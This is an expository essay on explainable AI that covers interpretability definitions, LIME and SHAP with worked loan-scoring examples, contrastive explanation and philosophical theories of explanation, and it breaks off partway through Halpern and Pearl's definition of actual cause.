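# What Counts as an Explanation of an AI System, and How Agent-Based Accounts of Explanation Differ

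## The basic vocabulary of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs and actions of AI systems understandable to people. It draws on computer science, psychology and philosophy. Its researchers have never agreed on what its main terms mean, partly because people who ask for an explanation can want very different things.

A bank might screen loan applications with a program that has learned from past loans who tends to repay. An applicant who is refused and asks for an explanation probably wants to know which entries on the form counted against them. A regulator looking at the same refusal may care more about whether the program treats some group worse across thousands of applications. If a hospital delivery robot skips the short corridor to the pharmacy and takes a longer route, a nurse who asks why expects to hear what the robot was trying to do and what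 it had registered about the corridor, and would find a list of sensor readings with numerical weights a strange reply.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two meanings of "why". A person asking it may mean "how come?" and want an account of a process, or mean "what for?" and want a reason. Miller (2018) repeats Dennett's examples in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. The applicant is mostly asking "how come?", and the nurse is mostly asking "what for?"

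The explanandum is the thing to be explained, which here is the refusal or the detour. It could also be a whole plan or a program's general behavior. The explainer gives the explanation and the explainee receives it, and either may be a person or a program. Miller points out that "explanation" covers two processes and a product. The first process is the thinking by which an explainer finds the causes of an event and picks out a few of them. The product is the resulting statement. The second process is the exchange in which the explainee comes to understand, or doesn't. A refusal letter is a product, and the exchange can fail even if every line of the letter is true. Much also depends on what the explainee expected to happen instead, which the next section discusses.

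An explanation, as the term is used here, describes how a system produced an output. A justification gives reasons for thinking the output is a good one, and need not describe how the system produced it. For example, "People with three late payments often default" may justify refusing a loan even if the program that refused it never used data on late payments. Similarly, if a robot takes a long route because of an error in its map, the choice could still be justified because that route is safer at that hour.

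*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan to distinguish local from global explanations. An applicant wants a local explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision, while someone looking for bias wants a global explanation, which gives the patterns that hold across all decisions. A feature (one field of the input, such as income) can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all for a particular applicant.

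Explanations also differ in whether they are outcome-based, describing which outputs go with which inputs, or process-based, describing the computation in between. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates the difference with a program that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again after release. Both features correlate with race in the American data that Rudin discusses. Somebody could therefore build a second model that uses race, match most of the program's predictions, and conclude that a defendant scored badly for being black. That would be a false account of how the program made its prediction, because the program uses only age and criminal record.

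Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race had a weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it to check.

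A surrogate is a model built to imitate another model in a form that people can read. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the output; NIST, the US standards institute, calls this explanation accuracy. Some authors treat fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, which obscures the difference shown in Rudin's example.

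One way to avoid the gap is to use a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. The alternative, post-hoc explanation, is to keep a model that nobody can read directly, usually called a black box, and produce an account of it afterwards.

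### Scoring the inputs: LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, which scores each feature for its part in a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a surrogate, a small linear model (a weighted sum), to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

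LIME can reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. In the example they showed, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. But LIME's surrogate approximates the black box only near the input it was fitted to, and if the black box is highly nonlinear even there, a weighted sum may not describe it faithfully.

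SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it brings. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one fixes what it means for a feature to be missing, only one set of additive scores meets three conditions:

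- the scores add up to the actual prediction;
- a missing feature scores zero;
- if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

The arithmetic is simple for a linear model with independent features, where a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 40 points, adds 5 for each $10,000 of income, subtracts 6 for each late payment and half a point for each percentage point of debt ratio, and lends to anyone who scores 40 or above. The average applicant earns $50,000, has one late payment and a debt ratio of 30%, and scores 44. Another applicant earns $40,000, has three late payments and a debt ratio of 36%, and scores 24.

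| Feature | Calculation | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 × (4 − 5) | −5 |
| Late payments | −6 × (3 − 1) | −12 |
| Debt ratio | −0.5 × (36 − 30) | −3 |
| Total | 24 − 44 | −20 |

Late payments lowered the applicant's result the most. But the attribution scores measure the distance from the average applicant, while the applicant needs to reach the pass mark. Even with only one late payment, the applicant would have scored 36, and the bank would still have refused.

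### Four definitions and what turns on them

Lundberg and Lee call any interpretable approximation of a model an "explanation model". Rudin thinks such approximations should be called "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects what a bank has to do to explain a model's predictions.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated two ideas. Post-hoc interpretability is useful information drawn from a model after training, which need not show how the model works. Transparency is some grasp of how it does work, and Lipton finds it at three levels:

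- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step from input to output in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

The three-line lending formula plausibly has all three properties. With four hundred features, nobody could simulate it. If anonymous composite variables replaced income and debt, it would no longer be decomposable, though a person could still compute it by hand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a later survey of the field, treats the levels as nested, so that a simulatable model must also have the other two properties. The example with composite variables suggests that Lipton was right to keep them separate.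 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They would test it on people where possible, for example by asking them to predict the model's output. The explanation can be the model itself or something produced afterwards. They argue that some systems, such as those that sort letters by postal code, do not need explaining because people have studied the problem well and trust the results. A system does need explaining when its designers could not specify everything they care about, such as fairness in lending.

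Rudin treats interpretability as a property of the model. An interpretable model's form is constrained so that the model is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. For example, it might use few features or produce a risk estimate that can only rise with the number of late payments. Rudin adds that no single definition will work for every domain. Rudin also argues that a surrogate must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case in ten, and the reader may be unable to tell which.

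Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define an interpretation as a function that takes in the learning algorithm and its data and returns a representation of the algorithm's logic. For them, an explanation is the understanding a user gains from that representation, so two people can get different explanations from the same representation. They call a representation "transparent" only if the user readily understands it and it matches how the system decides.

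Suppose the bank uses a deep neural network, which has too many parameters for a person to read, and sends SHAP scores to the applicants it rejects. Is the system interpretable?

| Definition | Answer for this bank |
|---|---|
| Lipton | Not simulatable or decomposable; interpretable post hoc if the scores serve a stated purpose |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes, if tests show that people understand the scores |
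| Rudin | No; the scores summarise predictions, and the model stays opaque |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | It offers an interpretation but is not transparent; it is explained only to those who come to understand it |

A bank that accepts Rudin's answer has to replace its model, while one that accepts Doshi-Velez and Kim's can keep the network and pay for user studies. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the bank would lose by replacing the model. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, see an apparent tension between accuracy and explainability, and illustrate it with a graph that they describe as notional. Rudin had already criticized an earlier version of that graph, from the US defence research agency DARPA, because it wasn't based on data. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in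 performance, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data. Rudin's position is the more convincing one for tables of meaningful features, such as loan applications. It is weaker for camera images, where Rudin grants that deep learning brought large gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), another survey, warns that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues mistakenly describe Rudin as using "interpretable" and "explainable" almost interchangeably, though Rudin's whole paper depends on the difference.

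### Explaining predictions and explaining agents

Most of these definitions were developed for programs like the bank's. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, call this branch data-driven XAI, which explains how a learned model got from its input data to a decision. Goal-driven XAI, or explainable agency, covers agents and robots that explain their actions to lay users. In the 62 goal-driven papers they reviewed, robot navigation was among the most common scenarios, behind only tasks that robots share with people. They also argue that robots should explain their actions because people readily attribute beliefs and intentions to them. A nurse who gets no explanation will make one up, and it may be wrong.

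The field began before either branch took its present form, with expert systems such as MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. MYCIN worked from if-then rules written by its makers, and it could tell a doctor why it was asking a question or how it had reached a conclusion by citing the rules involved. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could do this. MYCIN's answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they reported the rules the program had used, but they were less good at meeting the listener's needs. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider such raw traces better suited to debugging, and note that the builders of these early systems never clearly defined what an explanation was.

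Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems, then returned when learned models, which have no readable rules, began to outperform them. DARPA launched its XAI programme in May 2017 and ran it for four years. Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can give a user their rationale, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The programme set problems in two areas, similar to the bank and robot examples: helping analysts judge what a program had flagged in large datasets, and helping operators direct autonomous vehicles.

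The autonomy problems also made the branches harder to separate, because those systems learned how to act by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these reactive agents with BDI agents, whose programmers give them explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI robot can look up the belief that sent it down the long corridor. A robot that has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations may have no such belief. If it tells the nurse that it thought the short corridor was blocked, its answer is a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness is as open to doubt as that of any surrogate for the bank's model.

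## Why this rather than that: the question behind an explanation

A nurse who asks the delivery robot why it took the long route to the pharmacy probably wants to know why it didn't take the short one. But the nurse may instead have expected the robot to stay in its dock until noon, or expected a different robot to make the trip. "There was a spill on the short route" explains why the robot didn't take the short route, but not why it left before noon or why another robot didn't go.

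The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in 1981 with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all instead of earning an honest living. Sutton's reply may well have been true, but it only explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery stores.

Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". A contrastive explanation cites only what made the difference between the two.

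### Van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so that a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. Three things fix which question somebody is asking:

- The topic is the statement to be explained, such as "the program refused this applicant".
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as "refused" and "approved".
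- The relevance relation determines what sort of reason the questioner wants.

The answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on the contrast class. If the alternative is eating the pear, a good answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If the alternative is refusing the apple, the answer has to mention Adam's motives. The relevance relation can also change while the topic and contrast class stay the same. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it or that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

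"Because A" is then a direct answer if A and the topic are both true, everything else in the contrast class is false, and A stands in the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class. For the loan applicant, the relevance relation might cover only entries on the form, so "three late payments" would count. A developer looking at the same refusal might want to know about the program's training, and would learn more from hearing that the old loan records included hardly anyone who paid late but still repaid their loans.

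A question can also have a false topic. If the program approved the loan and a clerk posted the wrong letter, the right response to "Why did it refuse me?" is to correct the question, because answering it as asked would mean giving reasons for a refusal that never happened.

Van Fraassen was less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones, but proposed three tests. The reason should be likely to be true, it should favour the topic over the alternatives, and no other answer should make it irrelevant. Van Fraassen illustrates the last test with a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men only because more women applied to departments that turned most people away. If Janet applied to history and failed to get in, "Janet is a woman" looks like an explanation until one learns how selective the history department is, after which Janet's sex makes no difference to the odds.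 Rudin's complaint about the analysis of COMPAS is similar, in that age and criminal record may make race irrelevant.

### Finding the difference

Many true and relevant facts may lie behind a decision, and an explainer has to choose among them. Miller credits the philosopher Germund Hesslow with the first clear account of how the foil guides that choice. For Hesslow, an explanation should show why one object has a property that the objects in some comparison group lack. A factor therefore belongs in the explanation only if it helped cause the property in the object and is absent from the comparison group.

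Suppose a barn burns down after somebody drops a cigarette into dry hay. The fire needed the cigarette, the dry hay and oxygen. If we ask why the barn burned that day rather than the day before, the cigarette explains it, because the hay was just as dry the day before. If we ask why this barn burned rather than a neighbour's, where somebody also dropped a cigarette but the hay was damp, the dry hay explains it. Oxygen helped cause the fire but was present in every case, so it explains neither difference.

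The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) proposed a similar rule, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite something that helped cause P and show that nothing like it occurred in the history that led to Q not happening.

A birdwatcher might ask why an image classifier labelled a photograph "crow" rather than "magpie". The bird has a black head, bill and belly, and all three may have pushed the classifier towards "crow". Magpies also have black heads and bills, but their bellies are white, so the answer should cite the belly. If the birdwatcher had asked why "crow" rather than "raven", the belly would not help, because ravens are black all over. The answer might instead cite the bill, which is smaller than a raven's.

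The black belly separates the two species, but it explains the label only if the classifier responded to it. If most magpies in the training photographs stood on lawns, the classifier may have learned to detect grass instead. There is also only one photograph, so there is no second history in which to look for the missing event. Lipton concedes in *Making a Difference* that the rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. It is harder to apply to the question of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. For the crow, one has to imagine what the classifier would have registered in a picture that it labelled "magpie".

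David Lewis proposed a different test, in which the explanation must cite something that was a cause of the fact but would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, in which case it would not explain his choice. The Difference Condition avoids this problem because it requires that there was no corresponding invitation from Oxford.

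The lending formula from the previous section, with its pass mark of 40, shows the role of the foil. Suppose the applicant who scored 24 asks why the bank lent to somebody else.

| Person | Income | Late payments | Debt ratio | Score | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $40,000 | 3 | 36% | 24 | |
| Neighbour | $40,000 | 0 | 36% | 42 | Late payments |
| Colleague | $80,000 | 3 | 36% | 44 | Income |
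| Cousin | $60,000 | 1 | 30% | 49 | Income and late payments together |

The comparison with the cousin is harder because the applicant and the cousin differ in payment record, income and debt ratio. The applicant would have scored 36 with the cousin's payment record alone and 34 with the cousin's income alone. With both, the applicant would have scored 46 and got the loan. Either one combined with the cousin's debt ratio would still have fallen short. Lipton lists how to choose among several differences as an open question for the theory. Arithmetic can settle it here only because the scoring formula is known.

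SHAP scores also contain a foil, the average applicant, so they are a direct answer only for someone who wants that comparison.

### Kinds of question

Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who separate four types of explanatory question:

- Plain fact: why does this object have this property? For example, why did the program give this applicant 24 points?
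- P-contrast, between properties: why this property rather than that one? Why did the classifier label the photograph "crow" rather than "magpie"?
- O-contrast, between objects: why does this object have one property while that object has another? Why did the bank refuse this applicant and lend to the neighbour?
- T-contrast, between times: why does the object have one property now when it had another before? Why did the robot take the long route today when it took the short one yesterday?

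In later work, Miller sorts contrastive questions into two kinds, according to whether the foil is hypothetical or a real second case. "Why did the robot take the long route rather than the short one?" has a hypothetical foil, so the explainer has to work out what would have led the robot to take the short route. "Why did the robot take the long route when the other robot took the short one?" has a real foil, so the explainer can compare the two robots' logs. The second kind is often easier to answer, but the comparison may turn up differences that had nothing to do with the choice, such as the robots' serial numbers.

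Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every plain-fact question has an implicit foil. They think people ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and contrastive questions when something surprises them. This seems right. A developer who asks how a score came about may want the whole calculation, and a contrastive answer would leave most of it out.

When there is a foil, people often don't state it. Miller, following Lipton, notes that if a bare "why P?" meant "why P rather than not-P?", a full answer would have to give all the causes of P. Lipton adds that the question is too vague to answer well, because there are too many ways for something not to happen. The robot might have avoided the long route because its battery was flat, the pharmacy was shut or the nurse cancelled the order. Naming the short route as the foil makes most of these irrelevant.

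*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reports that agents facing complex moral tasks cannot yet accurately infer the foil from an open question such as "why this decision?". It recommends contrastive explanations when there are only two possible decisions, when the contrast is always the same, or when people have time to state it. The bank's program meets the first condition. A hospital robot with dozens of possible routes and tasks may have to ask the nurse for the foil or guess it.

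### How people select causes

Miller's review, which drew on more than 250 works, has four main findings:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- Explanations are selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and settle on one or two causes out of a possibly enormous number.
- Probabilities matter less than causes. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%.
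- Explanations are social. The explainer chooses what to mention in light of what the explainee seems to believe already.

The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger illustrates how people select among causes. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite the seals, because oxygen is present at every launch and most launches end well. Psychologists have tested this kind of selection in the laboratory.

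Beller and Bender (2015), in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, asked 111 students at the University of Freiburg whether a piece of wood floats on water because of the wood or because of the water. Neither answer is physically better, since floating depends on the densities of both. With no comparison given, 68.4% chose the wood. When students were first told that a piece of coal sinks in water, 90.0% chose the wood. When they were first told that the same wood sinks in oil, only 33.3% chose the wood, and the rest chose the water.

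Whether this is a mistake depends on which question the students were answering. If they were answering the plain question, the sentence about coal or oil should have made no difference. But if they took that sentence to supply a foil, most of them answered correctly, because the wood is what distinguishes wood in water from coal in water. The students' explanations support the second reading. Across these tasks and versions with unnamed objects and liquids, the share of explanations that mentioned a comparison rose from 35.5% to 64.4% when the question contained one. But the students could not choose "both equally", which probably exaggerated the result. In a second experiment, Beller and Bender let a new group divide the credit on a sliding scale, and the comparison had a smaller effect.

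People also favour unusual causes. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) told 999 people about Joe, who wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. The researchers varied the chance of drawing each colour from 10% to 100%, making a hundred combinations. Joe always drew both balls and won. Participants gave 4,964 ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused the win.

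Joe needed both balls every time, so a simple test of necessity would treat them alike. But people agreed more strongly that the green ball caused the win when green balls were rare, and less strongly when blue balls were rare. In another experiment, where either ball was enough to win, people instead gave the green ball more credit when green was common. An AI system that always cited the most unusual input would therefore fail to match human judgement whenever any one of several inputs could have produced the output alone.

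*Plural Causes* describes how people's selection of causes depends mainly on the rule that connects causes to the outcome and on how normal each event seems. It also finds that people sometimes select more than one cause. Giving more than one suits the comparison with the cousin, because citing only the late payments would mislead the applicant.

### Temple's objection

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?". If he is right, one can answer the question by explaining separately why P happened and why Q did not. When P rules out Q, explaining P is enough.

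Lipton replies that Temple's proposal often fails because many foils are compatible with the fact. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's illness didn't protect Jones, so explaining why Smith fell ill doesn't explain why Jones stayed healthy. But if only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains the difference between them. The proposal also fails when the foil is incompatible with the fact. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where Johnson runs unusually well and Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams, who also specialises in high-altitude races. On Temple's view, whatever explains Johnson's win should explain why Johnson won rather than any of the other runners.

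A defender of Temple could still say that the foil only signals which part of the full explanation the questioner wants. Several philosophers have defended non-contrastive analyses, and the dispute isn't settled. It matters less for AI than it might seem, because a system has to identify the part the questioner wants on either view. Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke illustrates this need. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the engine also needs to run normally. An owner who removed one of those might ruin the engine, so the owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

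### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

Van Fraassen's account has a different problem because its definition of a why-question puts no limit on the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that almost anything can then explain almost anything. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, recount their example, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the planets would then count as an answer.

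Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen does limit which factors can be relevant to an explanation. Only factors that accepted science treats as relevant can qualify, and context then determines which of those matter. Astrology is not accepted science, so one should reject the astrological question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, agrees that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context. But Kitcher and Salmon also argue that if van Fraassen does restrict relevance, he has to accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he wants to deny. Lloyd and Anderson answer that Kitcher and Salmon can themselves rely only on accepted science when they reject astrology.

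I find no need to settle the metaphysics to see the practical problem.

In van Fraassen's account, accepted science limits which relevance relations an explanation can use. For an AI system, that limit has to come from the facts about what the program used. The form of the applicant's question doesn't stop a bank from adopting the relevance relation "sounds like a sensible reason to refuse a loan", and its answers would then only be justifications. The limit can't be enforced if nobody can tell which inputs a neural network relied on.

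### Persuasion and truth

Miller recommends that AI systems explain themselves in ways that suit how people select and judge explanations. But people sometimes prefer explanations that are less likely to be true. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, which Miller describes, participants read about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Many preferred the single disease even when given figures showing that the combination was more likely, although the figures weakened the preference. A program that chose diagnoses the same way would sometimes give people the wrong one because they liked it better.

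Miller goes further and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in a positive way. This is bad for the loan applicant, who may spend a year fixing the wrong thing or accept a decision they had grounds to challenge. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree with Miller that answers to why-questions should be contrastive, selective and social, but they want such answers to help people contest decisions. They also warn that a simplified model can mislead a lay person who takes it as an explanation without knowing where it is unreliable.

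Choosing causes by the foil is easier to defend than choosing them by their appeal, because the Difference Condition selects only from real causes. An explainer who follows it leaves some causes out but need not say anything false. The omitted causes can still matter. If a software fault takes ten points off everyone's score, a rejected applicant who asks why the neighbour got a loan will not hear about the fault, because it affected them both.

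There is also some evidence that people learn more from fuller explanations. Miller reports a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who varied how correct a song recommender's explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Participants understood the program best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort to use. Correct explanations that left out causes were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Those participants were trying to understand how a recommender worked in general, whereas a refused applicant may want to understand one decision. A short contrastive answer could serve the applicant well if they can ask a further question with a different foil.

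## What makes an answer explanatory: laws, causes, counterfactuals and mechanisms

A foil helps an explainer choose among the facts behind a decision, but a fact explains the decision only if it stands in the right relation to it. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what that relation is, proposing deduction from laws, statistical relevance, causal processes, unifying patterns and dependence under intervention. Each proposal has some counterpart among the methods for explaining AI systems.

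The proposals are easier to compare using a simpler lending rule than the earlier points formula. A lender approves anyone who earns at least $40,000 and owes at most $10,000. It also approves anyone with a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. One applicant earns $35,000, owes $12,000 and has no guarantor, so the lender refuses the loan.

### Laws and statistical relevance

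In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises must be true, what is being explained must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* uses Hempel's examples to show what counts as a law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law and can help to explain why a particular gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" can't explain why one member is bald, because it is true only by accident. On this account, we understand an event when we see that the laws and the circumstances gave us reason to expect it.

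The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. But one can also deduce the height from the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, anyone who knows the lender's rule can deduce from a refusal that the applicant has no guarantor, but the refusal doesn't explain why the applicant has none.

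Deductions can also contain irrelevant premises. No man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them. It follows that Jones won't get pregnant, but he wouldn't get pregnant without the pills either.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a proposal by Erasmus and others to apply the deductive model to neural networks. The network's configuration serves as the law, the input serves as the circumstances, and the output is deduced from the two. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network is anything like a law, and point out that researchers don't explain networks this way in practice. The proposal also makes explanation too easy, because anyone able to run the network could explain all of its outputs by writing out the arithmetic, even though the applicant would understand no more than before.

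Wesley Salmon tried to use probabilities to exclude irrelevant premises. On his 1971 account, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a population A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Among men, taking the pill makes no difference to the probability of pregnancy, so it is irrelevant. A full explanation divides the population into groups until no further division would change the probabilities, gives the probability for each group, and identifies the group that the case belongs to.

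An outcome doesn't have to be likely to have an explanation. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the toss and the coin's bias explain a result of tails just as well as a result of heads. Salmon accepted this consequence, though he knew many people would find it odd.

A more serious difficulty is that different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. Suppose air pressure affects both a barometer and the chance of a storm. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict the storm any better. The same would be true if the barometer changed the pressure, which then affected the chance of a storm. So we can't determine from the probabilities alone whether the pressure affects the barometer or the barometer affects the pressure.

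According to Schuster and Boge, the closest counterpart in AI is the information bottleneck framework, a theory of how networks learn to keep the information in an input that helps predict the output and discard the rest. They cite work showing that the framework corresponds to a generalised form of Salmon's account. Any explanation that only reports which inputs go with which outputs also has the barometer problem, as the dispute over race and COMPAS illustrated.

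### Processes, patterns and interventions

By 1984 Salmon had concluded that an explanation has to trace the causal processes and interactions that produced an event. He identified a causal process by its ability to carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it moves, but a shadow distorted by a bump regains its shape afterwards, so the moving shadow is not a causal process. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other, as two cars do in a collision.

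Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that this still lets in irrelevant facts. A billiard cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which passes some of it to the eight ball. The chalk and the momentum travel by the same route, but only the momentum explains how the eight ball moves. Tracing processes can also give too much detail. One could in principle explain the pressure of a gas by following each of its roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules, but that account would omit that almost any other arrangement of the molecules would have produced the same pressure.

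Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, is the AI research closest to Salmon's idea. It faces the same two problems. A record of every number that passes through a network would include many that made no difference to the output, and would not show which other inputs would have led to the same result.

Philip Kitcher argued instead that science explains by unifying, which means deriving descriptions of many phenomena using the same few patterns of argument. His answer to the flagpole problem is that we already explain the sizes of things by how they originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding new conclusions. Replacing the old pattern with it would lose conclusions, because many objects cast no shadow. This correctly rules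 out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow, but arguably for the wrong reason. If everything happened to cast enough shadows to measure, the two patterns would unify equally well, but the shadow still wouldn't explain the height.

AI researchers who look for general principles of learning are seeking this kind of unification. Schuster and Boge again mention the information bottleneck, though later work found that it applies only to a limited class of networks. Such a principle could help a developer understand why many networks behave alike, but it would do little to help a refused applicant understand the decision.

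James Woodward's interventionist account deals with these examples more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an intervention on C as a change to C that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation needs a generalisation E = f(C), the actual value of C, and information about how E would have differed for other values of C. It then answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

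Shortening the flagpole shrinks its shadow, but changing the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole. Jones can stop taking the pills without getting pregnant, and the billiard balls would move the same way without the chalk.

Woodward requires only that the generalisation keep holding under some range of interventions, so it doesn't have to be a law of nature. Hooke's law can explain how hard a spring pulls back, although it fails once somebody stretches the spring too far. The lender's rule can likewise explain a refusal even though the lender could change the rule tomorrow.

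Critics have asked what makes statements about interventions true. Woodward replies that ordinary science can answer this, just as we can use the theory of gravity to explain why a bottle would fall if we dropped it. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake raise another criticism, which matters more for AI. A more detailed description always lets us answer more what-if questions, so Woodward's test seems to favour the most detailed description. For a neural network, that would make the complete list of weights the best explanation available.

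Most familiar post-hoc methods assume something like Woodward's account, because they change inputs and record how the output changes. But changing an entry on a form is different from changing the applicant's circumstances. The program will respond to a higher income with the same debt, while in real life a better-paid job might require the applicant to move house and borrow more. Schuster and Boge similarly warn that SHAP does not generally establish causal relations, though it can suggest causes for researchers to test.

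### Causes of a single decision

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used the idea of intervention to formally define what caused a particular event. Their definition uses structural causal models, in which factors outside the model set the exogenous variables and an equation determines each endogenous variable. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. To represent an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and works out the consequences.

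For the lender, let I = 1 if the income is high enough, D = 1 if the debt is low enough, G = 1 if there is a guarantor and A = 1 if the lender approves. The equation for the decision is A = (I and D) or G. The applicant's circumstances set I, D and G to 0, so A is 0.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, give the version of the definition that Halpern prefers. A set of facts is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

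- AC1: The facts and the event are both true.
- AC2: The event would not have happened if the variables in the set had taken some other values, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values.
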